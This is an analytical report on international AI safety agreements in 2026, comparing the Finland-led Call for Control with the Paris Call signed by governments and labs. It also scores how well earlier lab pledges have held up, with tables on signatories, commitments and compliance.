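On 21 September 2026, a week before the White House lunch, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that no lab signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore. A twenty-first country had joined by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

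The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the countries whose leaders called for global oversight of frontier AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds at which states would meet. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He thought the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

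Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and labs together. About fifty people took part, many by video. They included Yoshua Bengio, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and executives from seven companies, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

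The governments that signed it disagree about who else signed. Canada's list, given in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), has six states, ten companies and four non-profit or research bodies.

| Group | Signatories on Canada's list |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
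| Non-profit and research bodies | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which are not on Canada's list of signatories, but omits Sakana AI. The leaders of those three states attended, so Dutch officials may have counted them as signatories by mistake, or the three may have signed after Canada drew up its list. Most news reports count six states. Anyone checking later whether a party has left will first have to confirm that it signed.

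The most powerful parties were mostly missing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Four non-profit and research bodies also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, whereas the White House accord gave civil society no place. But these four bodies made few commitments they could be held to, because the main duties fall on developers and governments.

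Every state on Canada's list except France had also signed the September statement, so comparing the two texts gives an idea of what these governments settle for when labs have to sign too.

| Subject | September, governments only | November, with labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing before release, plus independent evaluators with enough access | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
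| Serious incidents | Governments set up shared reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting |
| International body | UN members explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers build ways to shut down models within their control |

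The later text is weaker on the first three subjects, as critics of the labs' influence would expect. This also fits the argument that broad agreement tends to be shallow. The French presidency's summary, as ABC Color reports it, left out the qualification about testing, so readers of the summary would think the labs had promised more than they did.

The comparison is imperfect because in September governments were making demands of companies that weren't there, while in November the companies were making promises about their own conduct. It is easy to demand a lot from companies that haven't agreed to anything, and a weaker promise from OpenAI may do more good than a stronger demand that it ignores. The labs also accepted a duty to be able to shut down their models, which the September statement had not asked for and California's legislators had dropped from their second bill.

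It is unclear whether the labs will keep these promises. Libnanews notes in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the text has no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit doubts in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the declaration can achieve much without the United States and China.

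### How the agreements score

The table gives each agreement's position in early December 2026. The Standards Authority is missing because it does not exist yet.

| Agreement | Still in force | Parties still in | Obligations met | Content kept | Not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises, 2023 | Nobody has ended them | No announced exits | Partly; 53% on average | Yes | Partly replaced, by an accord that covers less |
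| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | No | No | Never tested | No | Replaced by weaker goals |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | Yes | No announced exits | 12 of 20 had published frameworks by the end of 2025 | The text is unchanged, but some frameworks are weaker | Partly replaced, by stronger law |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Not yet | No signatory has withdrawn; only the EU had ratified by September | Not yet due | Yes | Yes |
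| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes, as a statement | Yes | It creates none | Too early | Too early |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Too early | Yes, with dates added | Too early |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |

The three agreements from the autumn of 2026 are between four and eleven weeks old. Their survival so far is almost no evidence that they will last, since hardly any agreements collapse that quickly and nobody has yet had to give up much to comply with these.

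The older pledges are more informative. Labs kept their names on the 2023 and 2024 promises and did many of the cheaper things in them, such as publishing documents. They did worst on security, which costs money and which outsiders can't see. Only the promise to stop could have made a lab fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew its version before it had to act on it.

The White House accord will be the next to be tested, because the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. A lab that misses the deadline won't be able to blame vague wording. But outsiders will know whether a lab has met the deadline only if it names its auditor, which the accord doesn't require.
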